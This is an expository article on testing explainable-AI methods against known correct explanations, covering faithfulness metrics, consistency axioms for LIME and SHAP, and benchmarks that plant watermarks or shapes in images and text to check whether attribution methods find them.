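# Testing explanation methods against known answers: do consistent explanations turn out to be correct?

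## What it means to test an explanation method against a known answer

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of why AI models give the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, which are large collections of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network follows, and people can learn little from reading its weights. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, procedures that take a model, and usually one input, and produce an explanation of the model's output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this work from inspecting filters in image-recognition networks, around 2014, to methods that by mid-2024 could extract features from language models with billions of weights.

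An explanation method can be wrong. Testing one against a known answer means running it on a case where someone set the correct explanation, or part of it, in advance, and comparing the method's output with that answer.

One form of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a refused loan, the numbers might be −0.5 for existing debts, +0.2 for income and 0 for age. When the features are the pixels of an image, the numbers form a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

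A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries, called dictionary features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active on text about bridges and almost nowhere else.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as completing "the capital of France is" with "Paris". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the internal workings of neural networks, describes a way to look for the relevant components. Researchers run the model on the France prompt, replace one component's activity at a time with its activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and see which replacements push the answer towards "Rome".

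Finally, a language model can write its own explanation, for instance "I ranked this candidate lower because she has never managed a team". This explanation may not match what produced the ranking.

### Why accuracy is easy to score and explanations are not

A tester can score a model that names the animal in a photograph by running it on labelled photographs that were not in its training data and counting the correct answers. Explanations seldom come with such labels. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that having a correct explanation to compare with would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

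Human judgement cannot replace a known answer. Suppose a model answers "horse" and the heatmap highlights a patch of grass. The model may rely on the grass, in which case the heatmap is right and the model is flawed, or the explanation method may have failed. A person can't tell which from the heatmap alone. A heatmap that highlights the horse could also be wrong, because the model may in fact rely on the grass. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore warn against treating regions that people have marked as "correct" as the known answer, because a truthful explanation of a badly behaved model would score low.

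### Internal and external metrics

An internal metric scores an explanation using only the model and the explanation itself, while an external metric compares the explanation with a correct one known in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 papers that introduced automatic metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Only two groups require a known answer, which comes from the dataset in one group and from a transparent model in the other. The dataset group is the largest, with 119 references, but it includes metrics that rely on the human-marked answers just discussed.

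Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compare evaluating explanations without a known answer to evaluating clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. When analysts have no correct grouping to compare against, they use properties of the groups themselves, such as how tight they are.

Many internal metrics try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Two common ones apply to explanations that pick out a set of words *R* from a text *x*. Let *s* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

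- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the words in *R*), where a small drop is good;
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the words in *R*), where a large drop is good.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even though both seem to be reasonable tests of the same thing. They also show that each can conflict in this way with a third metric, infidelity, which measures how well attributions predict the change in output when the input changes.

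Two internal metrics can favor different explanations of the same prediction, as an invented example shows. A model rates the review "Not bad, good" as positive. Explanation A picks out "good" and explanation B picks out "bad". The rating stays positive if only "good" is kept but collapses if only "bad" is kept, so A scores better on sufficiency. Deleting "good" leaves "Not bad", which is still positive, while deleting "bad" leaves "Not good", which is not, so B scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, which have to be justified by the setting. A test result for one internal metric therefore does not carry over to internal metrics in general.

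Internal metrics for written explanations can be even less connected to the model's computation. For one part of a faithfulness score, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the model write five questions based on its own explanation and then judge whether the explanation contains enough to answer them, so a fluent but entirely false explanation could get full marks on this part.

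### Reliability, validity and the word "consistent"

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same reading for the same weight, but it is not valid, because the reading is wrong. A scale whose readings vary for the same weight cannot be right each time, so unreliability counts against an instrument, but reliability alone does not show that its readings are correct.

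Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied the distinction to explanation metrics. They note that a useless method can satisfy the formal rules researchers had proposed for good explanations. A method that gives every pixel in an image the same relevance provides no information about which pixels mattered, yet its heatmaps are continuous (similar images get similar maps), conservative (the relevance adds up to the model's output) and independent of how the network is implemented.

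In their own experiment, Tomsett and colleagues tested the reliability of the metrics. Using one image classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes, they scored four saliency methods and a plain edge detector, which does not use the network. The metrics were unreliable on individual images and did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues add that a true test of validity would need the correct saliency maps, which they did not have. Without those maps, their checks could show that a metric was bad but could not confirm that it was good.

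*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index, built on four axioms about how explanations should behave under small variations, and reports substantial failures in widely used methods. Those failures are informative, but a high score on the index would be much less so, because a method, like the bathroom scale, can be consistently wrong.

"Consistent" is harder to define, because authors use it for different comparisons. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, found that the names of criteria vary from study to study, and they still do. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), for example, measures agreement over ten runs of the same method and calls it stability, a word that other authors reserve for comparisons across similar inputs.

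| What the tester compares | What should hold | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same model and input | Same explanation | Consistency (Dembinsky and colleagues); stability (*Knowing What You Cannot Explain*); identity or stability (Löfström and colleagues) |
| Two similar inputs | Similar explanations | Continuity (Dembinsky and colleagues); elsewhere stability or robustness |
| Two different inputs | Different explanations | Separability or consistency (Löfström and colleagues) |
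| Two training runs | Same explanation | Consistency, in several older schemes |
| Explanation and model behaviour | The explanation fits what the model does | Fidelity, faithfulness |

The last row differs from the others because it compares an explanation with the model rather than with another explanation. "Consistency criterion" is clearer if it covers only requirements on how explanations relate to one another.

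Comparing explanations across training runs needs some care, because a researcher might retrain either the model or only the explanation tool. A model retrained from a different random start may reach the same outputs by another route. Two different explanations could then both be right, so Dembinsky and colleagues leave agreement across retrained models out of their definition of consistency. If the researcher retrains only the explanation tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, the model has not changed. Disagreement between the two resulting dictionaries is then a warning sign, unless the model has more than one valid explanation. Barez and colleagues list the instability of features across random starts among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

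### Two places to find the correct answer

A benchmark builder can define the correct explanation by how the data were generated or by what the model computes. Suppose a researcher generates loan records in which repayment depends only on income, then adds a postcode that correlates with income. The data-level answer is "income". But a model trained on these records may use the postcode and ignore income, in which case the model-level answer is "postcode".

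Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction and build their benchmark on model-level answers. They obtain these answers by removing or altering one part of an artificial input and recording how much the model's output changes. Researchers disagree about which kind of answer an explanation method should recover. This disagreement does not affect the test when the model has learned exactly the rule that generated the data.

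### The question, and how to put a number on it

When the correct answer is known, a tester can compute an internal and an external score for each item and check whether higher internal scores predict higher external scores. This test requires specifying what counts as an item.

A test may compare single explanations from one method. A doctor looking at one heatmap needs this kind of test, because she wants to know whether a good internal score is a reason to trust that heatmap. A test may instead compare methods, which helps someone choosing software, or training runs, which helps an engineer who has trained ten sparse autoencoders and will keep one. It can also compare rival metrics to find out which follows the known answer most closely.

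The answer can be yes for one version of the question and no for another. Method A can beat method B on both scores, on average, even if the internal score doesn't predict which of A's own explanations are right. Tomsett and colleagues similarly complain that metrics of the time assessed a method as a whole, although people who act on individual outputs need to know about the individual explanations.

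The usual yardstick is rank correlation, or Spearman's rho. It ignores the size of the scores and looks only at the order in which they put the items. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall tendency either way. Take five invented explanation methods, with higher scores better on both metrics:

| Method | Internal score | External score | Internal rank | External rank | Difference squared |
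|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.55 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.44 | 0.41 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When no two items tie, rho = 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared rank differences and *n* is the number of items. Here *S* is 4 and *n* is 5, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Suppose instead that A, which the internal metric ranks first, is really the worst of the five, and the others each move up a place. *S* rises to 20 and rho falls to 0, although the internal metric still ranks the other four in the right order.

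A high rho from a small sample may be due to chance. Five items can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those give a rho of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a value about one time in fifteen. Rho also doesn't measure how accurate the methods are, so all five could be badly wrong and still produce a rho of 1. There is no agreed pass mark either. Löfström and colleagues looked for threshold values in the surveys they covered and found none.

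Researchers also compute rank correlations between internal metrics. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, but two others showed no correlation with the rest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI evaluation, classifies this kind of agreement as convergent validity and distinguishes it from predictive validity, which is how well a metric predicts another relevant property. Metrics can agree because they share the same flaw, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are correct.

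### The case for known-answer benchmarks

Sharkey and colleagues published a review in January 2025 that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled from the views of some thirty researchers. They divide the study of a network's workings into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. They argue that the field had neglected the last step and had commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They cite interpretations that failed basic sanity checks, convincing ones that later turned out false, and cases where different approaches to the same phenomenon gave different accounts.

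When a person sets the weights of a small network by hand, the correct explanation of how it works is known, so a tester can check whether a method recovers it. The review gives the example of a circuit-finding tool whose developers tested it on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm.

Sharkey and colleagues then extend the idea from single hypotheses to whole methods, arguing that benchmarks have driven steady improvement elsewhere in machine learning. They say researchers can make suitable models either by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network runs exactly that program, or by training a conventional network under a constraint that forces it to follow an explanation chosen in advance.

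The argument from other areas of machine learning is an analogy, and its weakness is that constructed networks differ from ordinary ones. The review warns that focusing on toy models may favor methods that fail in realistic settings. In addition to tests against known answers, it sets a higher standard, that a method should beat the alternatives at some practical task.

*Pando* (2026) combines the two requirements. The rule behind each model's behaviour is a known decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. The paper scores a method by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new cases, compared with predictions made without access to the model's internals.

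## LIME and SHAP scored on three consistency rules

By 2018 there were many methods for explaining single predictions but no agreed way to tell which was best. Researchers mostly compared methods by asking people which explanations were clearer, which is slow and expensive. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposed comparing them automatically using three rules, or axioms, about how a method's explanations should relate to one another. Honegger applied the rules to LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, and concluded that SHAP's explanations were both more interpretable and more accurate. Honegger based the conclusion about accuracy on consistency alone, without comparing any explanation to a known correct one.

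### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, imitates a complicated model near one input with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, and it also works for models that predict numbers. To explain the predicted price of a house, LIME goes through five steps:

1. Take the house whose price needs explaining.
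2. Generate many random variations of the data and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the house.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted predictions.
5. Read the attributions off the simple model's coefficients.

LIME searches for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating the original model *f*, π gives nearby points more weight in that error, and Ω penalises complexity. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same house usually give different numbers.

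SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The value for feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

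where *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the features in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This amounts to adding the features one at a time, noting how much the output changes when *i* arrives, and averaging over all possible orders.

In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after cough, so its value is the average, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

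Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the missing feature might have taken. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations or on fast algorithms for particular kinds of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties, one of which they call consistency. This property compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Honegger's axioms instead compare explanations of one model.

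### The three axioms

Let *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ be two inputs, *e*ₐ and *e*ᵦ their explanations, and *d* a distance. Honegger requires the following:

- **Identity:** identical inputs have identical explanations. If *d*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) = 0, then *d*(*e*ₐ, *e*ᵦ) = 0.
- **Separability:** different inputs have different explanations. If *d*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) ≠ 0, then *d*(*e*ₐ, *e*ᵦ) > 0.
- **Stability:** similar inputs have similar explanations. For each input *j*, ρ*ⱼ* > 0.

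To find ρ*ⱼ* for one house, a tester measures the distance from that house to every other house, counting the predicted price as part of each house's description. The tester then measures the distance from that house's explanation to every other house's explanation, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Any value above zero counts as a pass.

The stability rule is different for models that predict a category. The tester sorts the explanations into clusters, one per category, and checks whether inputs with the same predicted category have explanations in the same cluster.

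Honegger treats all three as matters of degree and reports how often a method satisfies each one.

### What the experiments found

The first dataset covered more than 21,000 homes sold in and around Seattle. Honegger predicted their prices from 16 features using gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each one corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in price among the homes held back for testing.

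The second dataset held a year of hourly readings from 100 machines, and the task was to predict which of four components would fail, if any. Honegger trained boosted trees and a small neural network on it. Each SHAP explanation for the network could take over five minutes to compute, so the network comparison used a much smaller sample.

| Test | Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted trees (5,355 explanations) | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
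| | Separability violations | 134 | 28 |
| | Stability violations | 4 | 0 |
| | Mean stability correlation | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Machine failures, boosted trees (218,115 explanations) | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
| | Separability violations | 22,163 | 312 |
| | Stability violations | 164 | 316 |
| Machine failures, neural network (5,456 explanations) | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
| | Separability violations | 0 | 0 |
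| | Stability violations | 26 | 2 |

LIME's zero on identity follows from its random sampling. Honegger even suggests that a tester can settle this axiom by reading a method's documentation.

For separability, Honegger checked 28,670,670 pairs of houses. That is 5,355 × 5,354, so each pair was counted twice, and the violations come from 67 distinct pairs for LIME and 14 for SHAP. Both methods satisfied the axiom more than 99.999% of the time. For the machines, the thesis counted duplicate explanations instead of checking pairs. It gives LIME's success rate with the tree model as 88.7%, but 22,163 violations among 218,115 explanations make it 89.8%. SHAP's rate was 99.9%.

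LIME's duplicates are puzzling because the method draws new random samples for each input, so it should almost never return exactly the same numbers twice. Rounding could produce them, and so could a fixed random seed, the starting number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws. Honegger suspected that duplicates become more common as the number of explanations grows. That is plausible, since 40 times as many explanations make about 1,600 times as many pairs, but it would also make a separability score depend partly on how many inputs the tester includes.

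On stability, LIME did slightly better than SHAP at explaining the tree model's predictions for the machines, satisfying the axiom in 99.92% of cases against 99.85%. Honegger then looked at each category separately and found that LIME's lead came entirely from the "no failure" category, which made up nearly all the data. SHAP's explanations matched the predicted category better for all four kinds of failure, and the thesis counts this as a win for SHAP. Rare failures may well matter most to an engineer, but the verdict depended on Honegger's choice to favor the results by category over the overall rate.

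### Agreement with an earlier user study

Honegger planned to check the framework by seeing whether it reached the same conclusion as earlier research with people. The framework favored SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee's study had, but this agreement is weak support because there were only two methods to rank. A random choice between them would match the earlier study half the time, however many datasets were used. Before the experiments, Honegger had also predicted from SHAP's theoretical properties that it would win.

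The user study was small, and SHAP's developers, Lundberg and Lee, ran it. They recruited people online and asked them to divide credit in two simple situations. They collected 30 answers about the sickness score and 52 about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 between them, because the best score set the payment. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods.

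Participants in this study already knew how the output came about. They had to decide how to share the credit, and more than one division is defensible. Shapley values give the three men $3, $2 and $0, but someone could argue that the second man deserves nothing, because the group would have earned $5 without him. The study is evidence that people's sense of fair credit resembles the Shapley rule. It doesn't test whether SHAP can reveal what an unfamiliar model computes.

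Honegger calls the axioms necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and notes that validation with real people is still missing. Such a study would help show whether people understand the explanations, but not whether the explanations are accurate, because people cannot judge accuracy from an explanation alone.

### From consistency to accuracy

Honegger nevertheless takes high scores as a sign of accuracy, arguing that a method that fails identity "cannot possibly be accurate". Even if that were true, a method that passes could still be inaccurate. The identity rule is also too strict. Suppose a house's size adds $40,000 to its predicted price, and a method reports $39,900 on one run and $40,100 on the next. It fails identity as completely as a method that returns random numbers, though it is nearly right both times. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* avoids this problem by scoring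 the average correlation between runs, so small differences barely lower the score.

Three simple cases show how far the axioms and accuracy can come apart.

A method that returns the input's own feature values as its attributions would score almost perfectly on all three rules. It would explain a house with 3 bedrooms and 2 bathrooms as "bedrooms 3, bathrooms 2". The same house would always get the same explanation, and different houses would always get different ones, so the method would satisfy identity and separability perfectly, whereas SHAP broke separability on both of the larger tests. Stability would be nearly perfect too, because the distances between explanations are the distances between houses. The only mismatch comes from the predicted price, which Honegger includes on one side of the comparison. With all quantities on a common scale, that is one item in seventeen. Yet the method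 doesn't use the model at all, so its explanations would be the same for any other model.

Copying might do worse on the stability rule for categories, because inputs with the same predicted category need not resemble each other. Adding a large number to the first feature, a different one for each predicted category, fixes this by making the explanations cluster by category. The explanations then use the model's answer but still contain nothing about how the model reached it.

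Separability does rule out the simpler trick of giving every input the same explanation. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that this trick earns a perfect stability score. It also earns the maximum score of 1 on the Explanation Reliability Index from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* The index equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is how much explanations change under small variations. Its developers say it should complement measures of correctness, not replace them.

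**LIME with a fixed seed.** If a user fixes LIME's random seed, it draws the same samples every time and its identity score rises from 0% to 100%, but its accuracy does not improve. Suppose the correct attribution for a feature is $40,000 and three ordinary runs give $25,000, $38,000 and $61,000. With a fixed seed, LIME might return $61,000 every time, and the user would no longer see the variation between runs, which was the only visible sign that the number was uncertain.

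Honegger anticipated this and ruled that a method needing a fixed seed does not satisfy identity. The ruling is sensible, but the formula for identity depends only on a method's outputs, which satisfy it when the seed is fixed. Drawing many more samples would be a more legitimate way to stabilise LIME's explanations, but they would still depend on other settings, and a badly chosen neighbourhood can make them consistently wrong. Honegger notes that the size of the neighbourhood and the choice of distance heavily influence the explanations.

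Recent work on repeated runs leaves the same gap. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets to test whether the scores of features ranked next to each other stayed clearly apart from run to run. SHAP was generally steadier, but they decline to call either method superior. SHAP's scores also overlapped noticeably on two of the datasets, so not every version of SHAP is guaranteed the 100% that Honegger reported for identity. Conti and colleagues also prove that a method whose scores settle on the correct importances would reach the maximum on their measure. The same reasoning applies to a method whose scores settle on wrong values, as long as those values differ from one another.

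An accurate explanation can also break an axiom. Suppose a model sets the price of a house at $200 per square foot and ignores the color of the front door. Two houses of the same size with different door colors have the same correct explanation, which breaks separability. SHAP must break it here because Shapley values give zero to any feature that never changes the output, a property the thesis lists among SHAP's strengths.

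Honegger discusses a similar case, in which a fraud detector evaluates two card payments that differ only in the weather. Honegger accepts that identical explanations are correct in this case, and protects the separability axiom by assuming that the model has no more "degrees of freedom" than it needs to represent its prediction function. A model with an unused weather feature doesn't meet this assumption.

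The assumption removes the contradiction but makes the axiom hard to use. To know whether the assumption holds, a tester must know which features the model ignores, which is part of what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Honegger did not check the assumption for the models in the experiments and counted every duplicate as a fault.

Removing unused features doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a tree model splits lot size only at 5,000 and 8,000 square feet. Two otherwise identical houses with lots of 6,000 and 6,100 square feet follow the same path through every tree, so their correct explanations are the same even though the model uses lot size. Boosted trees work this way, so some of the SHAP explanations that Honegger counted as violations may have been correct.

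The conflict is worse when attributions describe how a model weights its features in general. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) and some benchmarks with a built-in answer treat the weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as the correct explanation. Those weights are the same for every input, so a perfectly correct method would fail separability on every pair of inputs.

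Correct explanations can also violate stability. If a model approves loans for applicants aged 18 or over and refuses them for anyone younger, applicants aged 17 and 18 may need very different explanations. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* notes more generally that an abrupt change in explanation may reflect an abrupt change in the model. Of the three axioms, only identity can fairly be required of explanations for every deterministic model, and even then a small random error in the explanation does little harm.

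### Stability without a fixed model

Later researchers kept parts of the framework but were more careful about accuracy. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) listed identity and separability in an appendix of possible criteria and noted that identity favors methods without randomness. Their main criteria separate faithfulness from low sensitivity, which is close to Honegger's stability. They measured faithfulness by resetting some features to a baseline value and checking whether the model's output changed in line with the attributions.

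Their results show that someone choosing a method by stability could pick the one that a faithfulness metric ranks last. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the simplest gradient method was the most stable of six methods and the least faithful. On hospital records, with ten features at a time reset to zero, SHAP was the most stable and the least faithful, while DeepLIFT was the least stable and the most faithful. The pattern was less clear on the third dataset, and changing the baseline or the number of features changed some rankings. Faithfulness here is an internal metric, so the results don't show which method was right.

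In a July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting go further and question whether a stability score describes a model at all. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They then compared each network's heatmaps at an earlier and a later stage of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They made the heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two related methods that combine gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network) differently.

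They mainly measured overlap, which is the area highlighted at both stages divided by the area highlighted at either. They also computed the correlation between the two heatmaps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
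| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++, and ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should either name the explanation method or hold up under several. Their results suggest that the claim should also name the measure, since ResNet50V2 has the highest correlation under both methods despite ranking last by overlap.

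This kind of stability differs from Honegger's because it compares two stages of training instead of two similar inputs. The networks changed between the stages, so a changed heatmap might be correct. Still, Honegger's results may show the same dependence on the model. On the machine data, LIME had fewer stability violations than SHAP when the model was boosted trees and more when it was the neural network, although the sample size and the SHAP algorithm also changed.

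Elangovan and Ting see two problems with picking the best explanation method for the job and reporting stability under that method alone. There is no agreed way to match methods to networks, and a developer could report whichever method gives the better score. They recommend choosing networks like DenseNet201, whose overlap barely changes between methods. However, two methods can have similar overlap scores and still highlight different parts of an X-ray, and even where they agree, they may not highlight the parts the network uses. Elangovan and Ting say that their metrics measure consistency, not clinical correctness.

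## Features planted in images, text and synthetic data

Honegger had no correct explanations to compare with those from LIME and SHAP. A tester can get correct explanations by building or altering the data so that only certain features can predict the label. An accurate model trained on such data must use those features, so the tester can check whether an explanation method points to them.

Planting a tempting feature doesn't establish a known answer, because a model may ignore it, and a heatmap that highlights it would then be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. Its builders gave each animal its own kind of background and treated the background as the only correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images, it was accurate on the animals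 alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together.

### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by first making the original content less useful. With two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A model that sees only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. At *r* = 0.5 it can only guess.
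2. Alter part of each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a model on the result and measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way.

A model that clearly beats the limit must be using the alteration. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

The correct answer must include every place where an alteration might appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top, so both edges count as correct for every image. Some earlier benchmarks counted only the watermark that was present, so they could mark correct explanations as wrong.

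Zhou and colleagues score a heatmap by the share of its total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the correct region. They say this share should be close to 100% if the model relies only on that region. For features unrelated to the label, such as a white border added to random images, the share should fall towards zero as the model becomes more accurate. For methods that select words instead of scoring them, they measure both precision (how many of the selected words are correct) and recall (how many of the correct words are selected), because a method could get full recall by selecting every word.

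### Birds, beer reviews and watermarks

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. They altered the photographs in five ways: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. They trained 100 networks with *r* = 0.5 and examined the 70% with accuracy above 95%. They tested LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and GradCAM (which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's later layers).

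SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in the correct region, which covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would score 40% and a correct one nearly 100%, so SHAP was about halfway between. It did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they would otherwise miss. All the methods had trouble when the clue was the absence of an alteration.

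When *r* is above 0.5, the birds also become informative, so the alteration's correct share of the credit is no longer 100%. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley rule to calculate how much credit for the accuracy the alteration should still get. For a network with perfect accuracy, adding the alteration first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most *r* to 1. Averaging the two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the alteration at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, which is at least 70% when *r* = 0.8. SHAP's attributions followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This mismatch is weaker evidence than the results at *r* = 0.5, because SHAP divides up a single prediction, not the accuracy.

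For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, which they could only do by using the articles. The researchers then looked at attention, the weights a network gives to words when it combines them, which are often read as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

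This network processes the whole review in both directions before it computes the weights, so its representation of "beer" may already contain information about the preceding "the". The weights could then accurately record one internal step and still mislead a person who reads them as a list of important words.

In another test, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, while the uninformative articles received 12.6%. When the informative articles were in the first half, one network put its attention on exactly those articles, but ten more runs didn't show the same clean pattern.

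Rationale models, in which one part selects words and another classifies the review using only those words, did much better. When all the articles were informative, nearly every model selected them almost perfectly. When only half were informative, one of the two types of rationale model often included uninformative articles. Rationale models do well on sufficiency by design, because the classifier never sees the words left out. The selected words can therefore be enough for the prediction even if some of them have nothing to do with it.

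Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. Researchers first train another model that must use a known feature, then check that the explanation method finds it. This test has limits, because their results show that a method that finds watermarks may miss a change of hue.

A dry run also needs a comparison model for which the feature is useless. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs and measured how well each network separated the classes. On their scale, 100 means that the network gives every dog image a higher "dog" score than every cat image, and 50 is chance.

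| Watermarks in training | Score on the same kind of images | Score when half of each class has the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 |
| 50% of each | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| None | 89.8 | 87.1 |

The first group's score fell sharply when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that these networks had learned to use it. Yet five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

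The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one in training. Some of that importance may be correct, since watermarks lowered these networks' score by almost three points. The first two groups allow a cleaner comparison, and the methods barely distinguished a network that used the watermark as a clue from one that had no reason to.

Clark and colleagues suspected that the methods were responding to bright pixels and sharp edges. They reversed the color coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now rated the area as less important with the watermark than without it.

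Comparing the methods with one another would not have exposed the problem, since all five highlighted the watermark whichever network they were explaining.

### XAI-TRIS

Altered photographs still contain much that the tester doesn't control. In an earlier benchmark from the same research group, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated the images from scratch. Each has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. A model has to tell the classes apart in one of four tasks:

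- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background.
- **Moving shapes:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

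The three backgrounds are independent noise in each pixel, noise smoothed so that nearby pixels resemble each other, and photographs. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. The correct answer is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, this set includes both possible positions, for the same reason that Zhou and colleagues count both edges.
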